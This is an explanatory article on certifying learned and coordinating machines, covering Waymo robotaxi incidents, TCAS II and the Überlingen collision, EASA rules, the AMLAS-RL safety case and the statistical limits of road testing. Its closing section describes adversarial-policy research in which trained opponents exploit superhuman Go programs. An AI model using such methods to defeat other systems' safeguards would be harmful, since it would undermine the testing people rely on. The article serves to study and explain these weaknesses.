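Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

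### Cars that get in each other's way

In spring 2026, dozens of empty Waymos began driving into a cul-de-sac in northwest Atlanta, turning around and leaving. One resident counted about 50 between 6 and 7 one morning, according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026). When residents put out a sign to slow traffic, the cars piled up. Freiberger's *Empty Waymo Robotaxis Swarm Atlanta Neighborhood, Circle Cul-De-Sac For Hours* reports eight trapped cars, while BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* reports a dozen or more.

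FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports that Waymo called the problem a "routing behavior" and said it had dealt with it together with its fleet partner. The nuisance came only from the number of cars turning around in the cul-de-sac, so a check on one car's driving would have found nothing wrong.

The evidence from Miami Beach is weaker. A 21-second video, reported in August 2026, shows two Waymos stopped at a junction while traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one turns right and the jam clears. Miami New Times couldn't establish when this happened, and the video doesn't show how the standoff began. Two copies of one policy can easily deadlock like this if they see mirror images of the same scene, but an over-cautious driver facing any other car could get stuck in the same way.

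Waymo confirmed a collision between two of its own cars. In December 2025, two empty Waymos touched at low speed on a congested dead-end street in San Francisco while one was making a multi-point turn, and they blocked a third, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

### Were these failures of learned coordination?

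None of these incidents shows that cars trained together had learned a bad convention. Waymo attributes them to how its software prioritized different hazards, to a changed predictor, to a queue of requests and to routing. Its driving software also isn't a single learned policy, since a separate onboard layer checks the paths that the learned part produces. In its recall notices, Waymo doesn't identify which of the faulty parts it trained and which it programmed.

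The incidents do show what happens when copies of one system meet the same conditions, and learned coordination would not remove that risk. Agents trained by self-play usually share one network, so they have the same blind spots. Shared conventions add to the risk, because if such a fleet learned to settle who goes first by some quirk of speed or angle, every car would do so at every junction.

An operator could reduce shared blind spots by running several separately trained policies, but those policies might not coordinate with each other, as happened with the Hanabi agents. Policies trained on the same data would probably share many blind spots anyway.

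### What the crash record covers

The main evidence in Waymo's favor is its crash record. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by December 2025 and now provide over half a million trips a week. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company says it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes. It told the city hearing that the reduction in serious crashes in San Francisco was 88%.

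Such a figure compares two rates:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{Waymo's crashes per mile}}{\text{estimated crashes per mile for human drivers}}.$$

If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance, a 95% reduction means Waymo had two. Two more crashes would lower the reduction to 90%, which would still be a large advantage. Small errors in the comparison could not easily explain reductions of this size.

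The human crash rate is the weaker part of the calculation. It has to come from similar streets, hours and weather. People also don't report every minor crash, so analysts have to estimate the missing ones. Underreporting matters less for serious crashes, since few of them go unreported. Waymo also calculates its own reductions. A separate analysis of federal data, in L.A. Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. This compares Waymo with its own past, so it doesn't test the comparison with people.

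An average over 100 million miles is also weak evidence about a particular road or release. Waymo opened freeways to passengers only in November 2025, so most of the miles in its record up to that December came from other kinds of driving. The school-bus fault was in the fleet for about two months, a small part of the record, and earlier miles couldn't have revealed it because the software that caused it didn't exist yet.

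Most of the incidents above don't count in the crash record because they involved no collision by a Waymo. These include the 11 closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, the 12 school-bus citations and the ambulance that lost 40 minutes. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation similarly concluded that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency services and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

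A fleet's safety record is harder to extrapolate when one trigger can affect every car at once, because a long run of safe days may not include the day that happens. After the San Francisco power cut, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). An earthquake could knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut the cars off from their remote assistants within the same minute.

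## What must a certificate show, and what do certifiers accept today?

Koopman demands proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. In aviation, road transport and industry, deciding what counts as proof is part of *certification*, a formal judgement that the evidence shows a system to be acceptably safe for a stated use. A government agency or an independent body usually makes this judgement, though US carmakers certify their own cars. Certifiers know how to judge machines whose behaviour engineers specified, even when the machines have to coordinate, as collision-avoidance computers on airliners have done in regular service since 1990. But there is no settled way to certify coordination that machines have learned.

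### From a hazard to a line of code

Conventional certification links each danger to a piece of the design. For the corridor robot it would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the hazards and grade them by how much harm they could do. One hazard is that the robot hits a person who steps out from behind a blind corner. In aviation, a failure that could destroy an aircraft has to be "extremely improbable", which means less than about one in a billion flight hours.
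2. They set a requirement for each hazard. Suppose a person may step out half a metre ahead, and the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. At speed $v$ it stops in time only if $0.2v + v^2/2 \le 0.5$, so $v$ can be at most about 0.82. The requirement becomes "no faster than 0.8 metres per second at blind corners".
3. They trace the requirement to the line of code that caps the speed, and to a test that drives the robot up to a corner and measures it. The trace also runs backwards. Code that serves no requirement is suspect, because nobody can say what it is for.
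4. They put everything into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It includes the assumptions, such as a dry floor.

An assessor who doubts the conclusion can check any link. If the floor is sometimes wet, the braking figure is wrong, so the speed limit has to come down, and the trace shows which line of code to change.

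For the most critical aircraft software, tests must also exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome.

### What learning changes

If the engineers replace this program with a trained policy, they can still list the hazards and work out the 0.8 metres per second, but they can't trace the requirement to a specific part of the network. If the robot slows at corners, it does so because of thousands of weights that also determine everything else it does.

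Test coverage also stops being informative. The code that runs a neural network does much the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so testing the robot in a single situation executes nearly all of it.

The requirements are also harder to write, because people tend to use learning where they can't spell out the right behaviour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, wrote in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026 that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through the "flow-down of requirements" (EASA, 2026). This is the stepwise breakdown that conventional development relies on. The developers of the Tartu cars had this difficulty with the rule about yielding at stop lines.

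### What interaction changes

Other steps fail because there are several agents, whether or not those agents were trained. In Altmann and colleagues' doorway scenario, the planning agents blocked each other even though they used a hand-written algorithm that any assessor could have traced line by line.

A requirement like "two robots never meet head-on" applies to a pair. Engineers can split it into a rule for each robot only if they first choose a convention, such as "keep right", and make sure that every robot follows it. Self-play training produces a convention but no explicit statement of it.

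The evidence also has to cover combinations of policies. Suppose five companies run robots in the same city and each has two software versions in use. That makes 10 policies and 55 possible pairings, counting each policy paired with itself. One more release adds 11 pairings. If three robots can meet at a junction, the original 10 policies allow 220 three-policy combinations, again counting repeats. A company can't run these tests on its own because it doesn't have its competitors' policies.

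| Step | One learned agent | Several interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| List hazards | Works much as before | Misses hazards that exist only between agents, such as deadlock |
| Set requirements | Hard where nobody can spell out the right behaviour | A requirement on the group doesn't split into one per agent without an agreed convention |
| Trace to code and tests | Fails, because no part of the network matches a requirement | Tests of one agent don't cover its combinations with others |
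| Argue the whole | Still possible, with statistical evidence in place of the trace | Has to cover shared failures and partners that change after approval |

A certificate for a coordinating group would therefore have to list the policies and versions it covers and show how they behave with copies of themselves, with other versions and with people. It would also have to state its assumptions about people in a checkable form and specify how many machines a single fault could affect. Because an update or a new competitor changes the group, the certificate would have to specify which changes make it lapse.

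### Coordination that engineers could certify

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which airliners carry, meets much of this list. It works independently of air traffic control and gives pilots a last-resort instruction when two aircraft are about to collide. A booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces its development to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Engineers first tried devices that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. These proved impractical, partly because the two aircraft must make complementary manoeuvres, which requires a reliable communications link between them.

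TCAS II queries the *transponders* of nearby aircraft, the radio units that answer radar with an identity and usually an altitude. It estimates the time until two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which the gap is closing. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds left. When the time gets short, TCAS II gives pilots a *traffic advisory*, a warning to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which tells them to climb, descend or otherwise keep the aircraft apart vertically.

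Two aircraft on a collision course face a vertical version of the corridor problem. They miss if one climbs and the other descends, but they may collide if both climb, and either could be the one to climb. TCAS II settles this with a written rule. The computer that chooses first sends its choice over a data link, and the other has to pick the opposite. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This tie-break is as arbitrary as anything self-play produces, but it is in a published standard, and it always gives an answer because every aircraft has a different address.

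The standard also lets a manufacturer show that its unit follows the standard instead of testing it with every other unit in service. After the 2008 update, three versions of the logic were due to be in service at the same time.

Developers tested TCAS II in millions of simulated encounters, with pilots in simulators and on prototype flights. Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the display hidden from the pilots, then for about 1,200 hours in 1987 with the display visible. United and Northwest together added more than 4,500 hours. The safety studies concluded that TCAS II would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, though it would also cause a few. Regulators accepted the added risk because the total would fall so much, which is a useful precedent for learned systems that prevent more harm than they cause.

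The FAA also states the assumptions behind TCAS II, and they can be checked. The other aircraft must report its altitude correctly, and pilots must respond as the designers assumed. The system is designed for up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles.

Millions of simulations did not reveal two problems that arose when people used the collision-avoidance system. Radar data had suggested that 90% of encounters would need an altitude change of less than 300 feet. In service, aircraft often moved much further, which disrupted controllers' work, so engineers revised the logic, the displays and the pilot training. They later found that pilots occasionally did the opposite of what the "adjust vertical speed" advisory meant, and changed its wording to "level off".

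### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS II collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. A Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet under the control of the same centre in Zurich. The German accident investigators' report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and an account of the Tupolev's recordings by the journalist Learmount give this sequence:

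| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb"; the crew keeps descending | TCAS: "descend"; the crew complies about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
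| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The two computers coordinated correctly. They issued opposite advisories 36 seconds before the collision, and these would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. But the Tupolev's crew had received the controller's order seven seconds earlier. An appendix to the BFU report records one crew member saying "It says 'climb'" and another answering "He is guiding us down".

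The BFU names both the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time and the crew's manoeuvre against the advisory as immediate causes. It also found that the regulations on TCAS, including the operators' instructions to crews, were "incomplete and partially contradictory". The rules for what to do when a computer and a controller disagreed had no single agreed meaning, although the message between the computers did. The company that ran the centre had also for years tolerated one controller working at night while the other rested.

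The logic also had a gap, because the two computers kept issuing their original advisories after both aircraft had begun to descend. After this accident and a near collision in Japan in 2001, where pilots had also manoeuvred against their advisory, engineers changed the logic so that it can reverse its advice in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. The FAA booklet dates the approved standard to June 2008, six years after the accident.

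TCAS II was close to the best case for a certifier, with two parties, a single choice and a data link, yet its certificate still depended on what people would do. A certificate for a learned fleet among pedestrians would also depend on what people do, and pedestrians have no training or procedures to follow.

### A table that engineers can inspect

The successor to TCAS II, ACAS X, is closer to a learned policy, because nobody wrote its advisories one by one. Its developers built a statistical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and put a cost on each thing they wanted to avoid, such as a near collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach, using

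$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

Here $s$ is the situation (the aircraft's relative altitude, climb rates, time to closest approach and current advisory), $a$ is a possible advisory, $c$ is its immediate cost and $P$ is the probability of each next situation. $Q(s,a)$ is the total expected cost of giving advisory $a$ now and the best advisories afterwards. In flight, the unit looks up its situation in the table of $Q$ values and gives the advisory with the lowest value. If a collision has a cost of 10,000 and an alert a cost of 1, the unit alerts roughly when doing so lowers the chance of a collision by more than one in 10,000.

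This is the mathematics of reinforcement learning with costs in place of rewards, and it has the same weakness, since the result depends on numbers that people chose. But the result is a finite list. Suppose engineers divide relative altitude into 100 steps, each aircraft's climb rate into 30 and the time left into 40. That gives 3.6 million situations, and a computer can check them all for advisories that make no sense. The Tartu cars observed up to 63 objects each. With only ten possible distances for each object, there are $10^{63}$ situations before counting speeds, which is too many to list in a table.

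The standards bodies approved a version of ACAS X for airliners in 2018. Its table stays manageable because it covers only encounters between two aircraft, but applying it separately to each of several intruders can produce poor or even catastrophic advice.

### Where aviation rules stand

EASA addresses the missing trace with *learning assurance*, which moves much of the burden of proof from the code to the training data and the learning process. The proof includes evidence that the system copes with situations absent from its training data. EASA published its first guidance of this kind in 2021, covering only systems that assist a human decision-maker (Aviation Today, 2021).

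Nobody can trace a learned output to a requirement, so EASA uses the declared conditions of use as a substitute, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of EASA's latest guidance paper. The developer argues that the system produced the output in conditions it was built and tested for, which makes it very important to describe those conditions well. Werner, Stefani and Christensen (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, observe that developers get no further guidance on how to do this. For coordinating machines, the description would have to include the other machines and their software versions, which the developer doesn't control.

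EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reprints the agency's statement that the rules apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone website, they also exclude systems that keep learning in service and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The rules would therefore exclude a replacement for TCAS II trained by reinforcement learning, because of both its training method and the possible consequences of its failure.

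The proposal is not yet law. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA still had to respond to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Reinforcement learning first appears in EASA's guidance in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. A concept paper isn't binding, but it shows developers what to expect. According to the EASA (2026) announcement, the new issue also adds "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Neither the announcement nor EASA's September conference paper covers learned systems that interact with each other. The conference paper suggests questions for regulators about one system at a time, from its intended function and data to how its operator detects unexpected behaviour after launch. The full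 concept paper is 239 pages long and may go further than these summaries.

Issue 03 would also formally credit the kind of trade-off that regulators accepted with TCAS II. According to mefby, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for assurance requirements one level lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic.

The standards bodies SAE International, in the US, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are jointly writing a standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, for developing and approving aircraft systems that contain AI. They planned to publish it at the end of 2026. Regulators usually accept compliance with such standards as a way of meeting the law.

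Pilots' representatives take a stricter position than EASA. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which considers "black box" systems unsuitable where nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks. EASA accepts some opacity and limits where the system may operate. The two positions differ mainly on whether good statistical evidence can replace an explanation, and that evidence is much harder to collect for coordination among several opaque systems.

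### Rules on the ground

Several rules apply to cars and robots, and they differ in legal force:

| Rule | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from a car that works as designed, when the design isn't good enough for the situation | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Voluntary specification |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots, including those that work next to people | Voluntary standard |
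| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU, including some with machine learning in safety functions | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness for listed uses and regulated products | Law; duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

ISO 21448 fits learned coordination best because it covers situations where a working design causes harm. The older standard for cars, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and nothing had malfunctioned when a Tartu car on the main road gave way to one on the side road. Under ISO 21448, developers look for such situations and try to reduce both the known ones and those they haven't discovered yet. Failures that arise only when two copies of a policy meet would usually start out undiscovered.

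In the US, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no government agency has to approve a car before sale. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well a computer drives. The federal regulator acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls, while states can restrict operation, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Self-driving cars therefore reach the public before any federal examiner has judged how they coordinate. In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of car before it goes on sale.

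ISO 10218 largely does not address what a robot has learned. One of its methods is to keep a minimum distance between a moving robot and a person, and the calculation is the same whether a person or a training run produced the robot's program. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.5 to stop. A person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption, covers 0.96 metres in that time, and the robot covers 0.35. The robot therefore has to start stopping when they are about 1.3 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors.

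The method keeps one robot from hitting one person, but does little to address coordination. Two robots could each stop at the correct distance from a woman in a narrow aisle, one on either side, and leave her with no way out. The standard also covers only industrial workplaces, so it wouldn't apply to robots in a hospital corridor.

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess machines whose safety functions use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before sale. In either case, a manufacturer can avoid the extra assessment by assigning the safety function to a conventional component and using the network for everything else. The law thus encourages the same separation that the designers of highway signs and trucks had already adopted.

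The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. The earlier new date applies to uses the Act lists by name, including safety components in road traffic management. A learned speed-limit controller like the one in Tennessee could fall into this category if installed in Europe. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. For aircraft, the Act works through aviation law, which is why EASA is writing rules.

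### A safety case for reinforcement learning

None of these rules tells a developer how to build the argument for a policy trained by trial and error. The most detailed proposal is AMLAS-RL, by Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. It adapts AMLAS, an established method for machine learning that builds the safety case during development instead of after it. The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle and without spending long in zones that might damage its cargo. It has six stages:

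1. Scoping sets the requirements for the system. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. The team translates these into requirements for the learned component. Here nothing changes, because the policy controls the whole vehicle. If it controlled only the steering, this stage would take real work.
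3. In ordinary machine learning, the team would now specify a dataset. A reinforcement learner generates its own data, so the team writes plans for training and testing and has to justify the simulator. A separate verification team writes its own plan, which the developers don't see.
4. The developers design the reward, train the policy and run their own tests.
5. The verification team tests the finished policy, especially in situations likely to cause trouble.
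6. The team integrates the policy into the real system and logs errors. For reinforcement learning, the log has to record sequences of events, since a bad outcome may come from a choice made many steps earlier.

The secret verification plan proved its worth in the example. The developers' policy passed all their own tests, so the verification team also started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle:

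| Requirement | Developers' tests (1,000 runs) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of runs | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| At most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of runs | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues sent it back to stage 3, which is how the method should work.

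The passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. With 500 runs, a success rate of 60.8% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The 57.6% result could also come from a vehicle that meets the target. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the tests report averages, and the average can be 15.5 steps even if many missions exceed 20.

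The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's journeys and checked the requirements against it with the program PRISM. The model gave similar figures, 60.4% success and 5.8% collisions. But the team had estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 simulated runs, so the result is another analysis of simulations, not a proof about the network.

The printed formulas contain two errors. The reward subtracts a negative penalty, which would add 10 points for a collision, and the property meant to check that the vehicle reaches its goal refers to the state defined as a collision. The results fit the intended versions, so these are almost certainly mistakes in the write-up. In a real safety case, an assessor would have to catch them, because a checking program will verify whatever property it is given, even the wrong one.

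The example has one vehicle and one stationary obstacle. If the obstacle were a second vehicle running its own policy, stages 1 and 2 would need requirements for the pair, such as a limit on deadlocks. Stage 3 would be much harder, because Imrie and colleagues ask that training cover the conditions of use completely and in a sensible balance. The team can do this for a stationary obstacle by placing it at random anywhere in the room. No similar procedure exists for choosing a partner's policy, because nobody has a list of all the ways a partner might behave or knows how common each would be.

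The independent verification team could still help by training or collecting partners that the developers never see, such as agents from other training runs, older software versions and models of people, and testing the vehicle with them. Cross-play, now a research measurement, would then become a condition of approval. A pass would be evidence only for partners like those the team chose, so the safety case would have to argue that the vehicle will not meet other kinds.

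## Why can testing alone not settle it?

Whoever has to approve a robot learns from a test how many runs there were and how many failed. Even a test with no failures supports only a limited claim.

Suppose the corridor robot passes people $n$ times and touches nobody. If it touches someone with probability $p$ on each pass, the probability of this clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

The larger $p$ is, the less likely the clean record becomes. Setting its probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

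$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot makes 3,000 passes without touching anyone, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it touches people in fewer than one pass in 1,000. The 95% means that a robot that touched people more often would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 passes without contact.

### Miles without a death

In 2013, 1.09 people died in US traffic for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive $3 / (1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

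The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths. After one death, the same confidence takes about 435 million miles, and after two about 580 million. A fleet can also be much safer than people and still fail the test. If its true death rate is half the human one, it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles.

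When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By September 2025 its successor, Waymo, had driven 127 million miles without a driver (CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025)). Waymo reports 271.3 million for June 2026, and its parent company's chief executive said in late October that the total had passed 300 million (观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026)). Tesla says its robotaxis have covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this figure may include miles driven with a human supervisor.

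The total has therefore passed 275 million miles, but that doesn't complete the test, which counts only miles without a death. Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Its published percentages imply about 3 crashes involving death or serious injury where human drivers would have had about 58. At the recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

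Most of these miles also came after the cars had started carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock asked how a developer could demonstrate safety before release, and their answer still holds for deaths. Waymo bases each release on a safety case and uses the mileage only as a check afterwards.

### Evidence that goes out of date

The $3/n$ bound holds only if the trials are independent and $p$ is the same in all of them. Neither assumption is safe for machines that interact with each other and with people.

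Software updates change $p$, but Waymo's figures pool the miles of all its releases. The company argues that splitting them would leave too few miles per release, and that studies of automatic braking also pool different versions. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the cars have prevented so far, but it provides less evidence about the release now on the road. A release that stays in service for two months covers about 33 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper bound is nine deaths per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate. Earlier miles count towards the new release only if it is at least as safe as the old one, and the school-bus fault shows that nobody can assume this.

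The surroundings change too. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure how the cars compare on freeways. People also adapt to the cars over time.

A growing fleet changes the traffic it drives in, because its cars meet each other more often. More than half of Waymo's 271 million miles came in the nine months after September 2025. Suppose a car meets another from its own fleet once every 1,000 miles, and one such meeting in 100,000 ends in a crash. These meetings then lead to one crash per 100 million miles. If the fleet on the same streets grows tenfold, each car meets another every 100 miles, and the rate rises to one crash per 10 million miles, even with the same software. Situations that require three of the fleet's cars become about 100 times as frequent per mile.

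The trials also aren't independent when many machines meet the same conditions. For trials that come in groups, statisticians use an *effective sample size*

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between two trials in the same group. If hospital robots make 3,000 clean passes in three days, and the correlation within a day is only 0.01, those passes are worth about 270 independent ones. The bound rises from one contact in 1,000 passes to about one in 90.

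Old evidence keeps some value, and engineers also have evidence from before the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's miles, although nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the robot touches people once in 100,000 passes, but think there is a 10% chance that a flaw raises the rate to once in 1,000. After 3,000 independent passes without contact, the probability of the flaw falls to about 0.6%. If they had initially put that probability at 50%, it would still be about 5%. Testing therefore adds to other evidence but can't replace it. The researcher agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

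### Counting the mixes

Testers don't have to wait for situations to arise on the road, since they can stage them. But there are too many to stage them all. Suppose six road users meet at a junction, and each belongs to one of 20 kinds, such as a cautious driver, a bus, a cyclist or a particular release of a robotaxi. Several can be of the same kind, so the number of possible mixes is

$$\binom{20 + 6 - 1}{6} = \binom{25}{6} = 177{,}100.$$

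This leaves out where the six are and when they arrive. If each can be in one of ten positions, there are about 96 billion mixes. If each can also arrive at one of ten times, there are about 90 quadrillion, and a simulator running a million scenes per second would need more than 2,800 years to run them all.

Most of these mixes are harmless variations on each other, and software testers have a reasonable way to cut the number. If a failure never needs more than three particular participants, testers need only cover every mix of three. There are 1,540 of those, compared with 8,855 mixes of four. But it is hard to know what limit is high enough. A deadlock at a four-way junction can involve four cars, and a queue for remote help can involve hundreds, so a limit of three would have missed both.

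### Making rare failures common in simulation

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods alongside road tests. GlobalSpec lists accelerated testing and simulators among their suggestions. A simulator can run faster than a road test without putting anyone at risk, but simply simulating ordinary traffic wastes nearly all the runs on uneventful scenes.

*Rare-event sampling* makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator, then corrects the results for that change. Suppose the corridor robot touches a walker only if she looks at her phone, veers towards the robot and then stops. If each of these has an independent 1% chance in the human model, contact happens once in a million passes on average. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million passes to produce about 100 contacts.

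Testers can instead make each of the three happen half the time. Contact then occurs in one pass in eight. They weight each contact by how much likelier they made it,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if run $x_i$ ends in contact and 0 if it doesn't, $P$ is the probability of the run under the human model, and $Q$ is its probability under the altered one. Each contact gets a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 8 in a million, and one eighth of that is one in a million, the right answer. A thousand runs are enough to estimate it to within about 16%.

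The method needs a good guess at $Q$. Testers who don't suspect that phones matter won't make them more common in the tests, and their estimate will probably be too low without any sign that something is missing.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the failure instead. The tester is itself a learning agent that controls the simulated people and the sensor noise. It looks for the sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that

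$$\text{maximises } \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{among runs that end in a failure},$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. A walker who runs backwards into the robot would also produce a contact, but such a run is so improbable that the search prefers the woman with the phone. Engineers used this method to look for near collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft system that picks its advice from a table. It gives them an example they can study and repair. It doesn't give a failure rate, and a search that finds nothing may simply have stopped too early.

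Both methods take $P$ from the human proxy, and errors in $P$ multiply. If real walkers do each of the three things 3% of the time instead of 1%, the contact rate is 27 times the careful estimate. If the proxy never turns round in the middle of a corridor, neither method can find a failure that happens only when somebody does.

### The choice of stand-in

Cornelisse and colleagues also ran their 10,000 test scenes with copies of the policy driving every vehicle, in place of the recorded people. The comparison shows how much a measured collision rate depends on who plays the other drivers. These figures count collisions of any kind, whoever caused them:

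| Policy | Collisions with copies | Collisions with recorded people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Self-play anchored to 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Self-play anchored to 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Imitation of 52 days of driving (SMART) | 6.1% | 4.4% |

The policy anchored to 30 minutes of data collides ten times as often with recorded people as with copies of itself. The imitation policy collides more often with copies of itself, so no standard correction can convert one rate into the other. The rate with live drivers could be higher or lower than both, because live drivers neither share the policy nor follow a recording.

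The scenes are also short. A policy that got through all 10,000 replayed scenes without a collision would have driven for only 25 hours in total, which is far too little to support a claim about road safety. By the $3/n$ bound, it could still collide about once every eight hours.

### Opponents trained to find the weakness

A system with high average scores can still have failures that a determined opponent finds easily. Gleave and colleagues showed this in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots that played simple contact games. They fixed a skilled player's policy and trained an opponent against it by reinforcement learning. The opponent often won without playing the game properly, for example by lying on the ground in odd positions that made the skilled player fall over.

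Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against it by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

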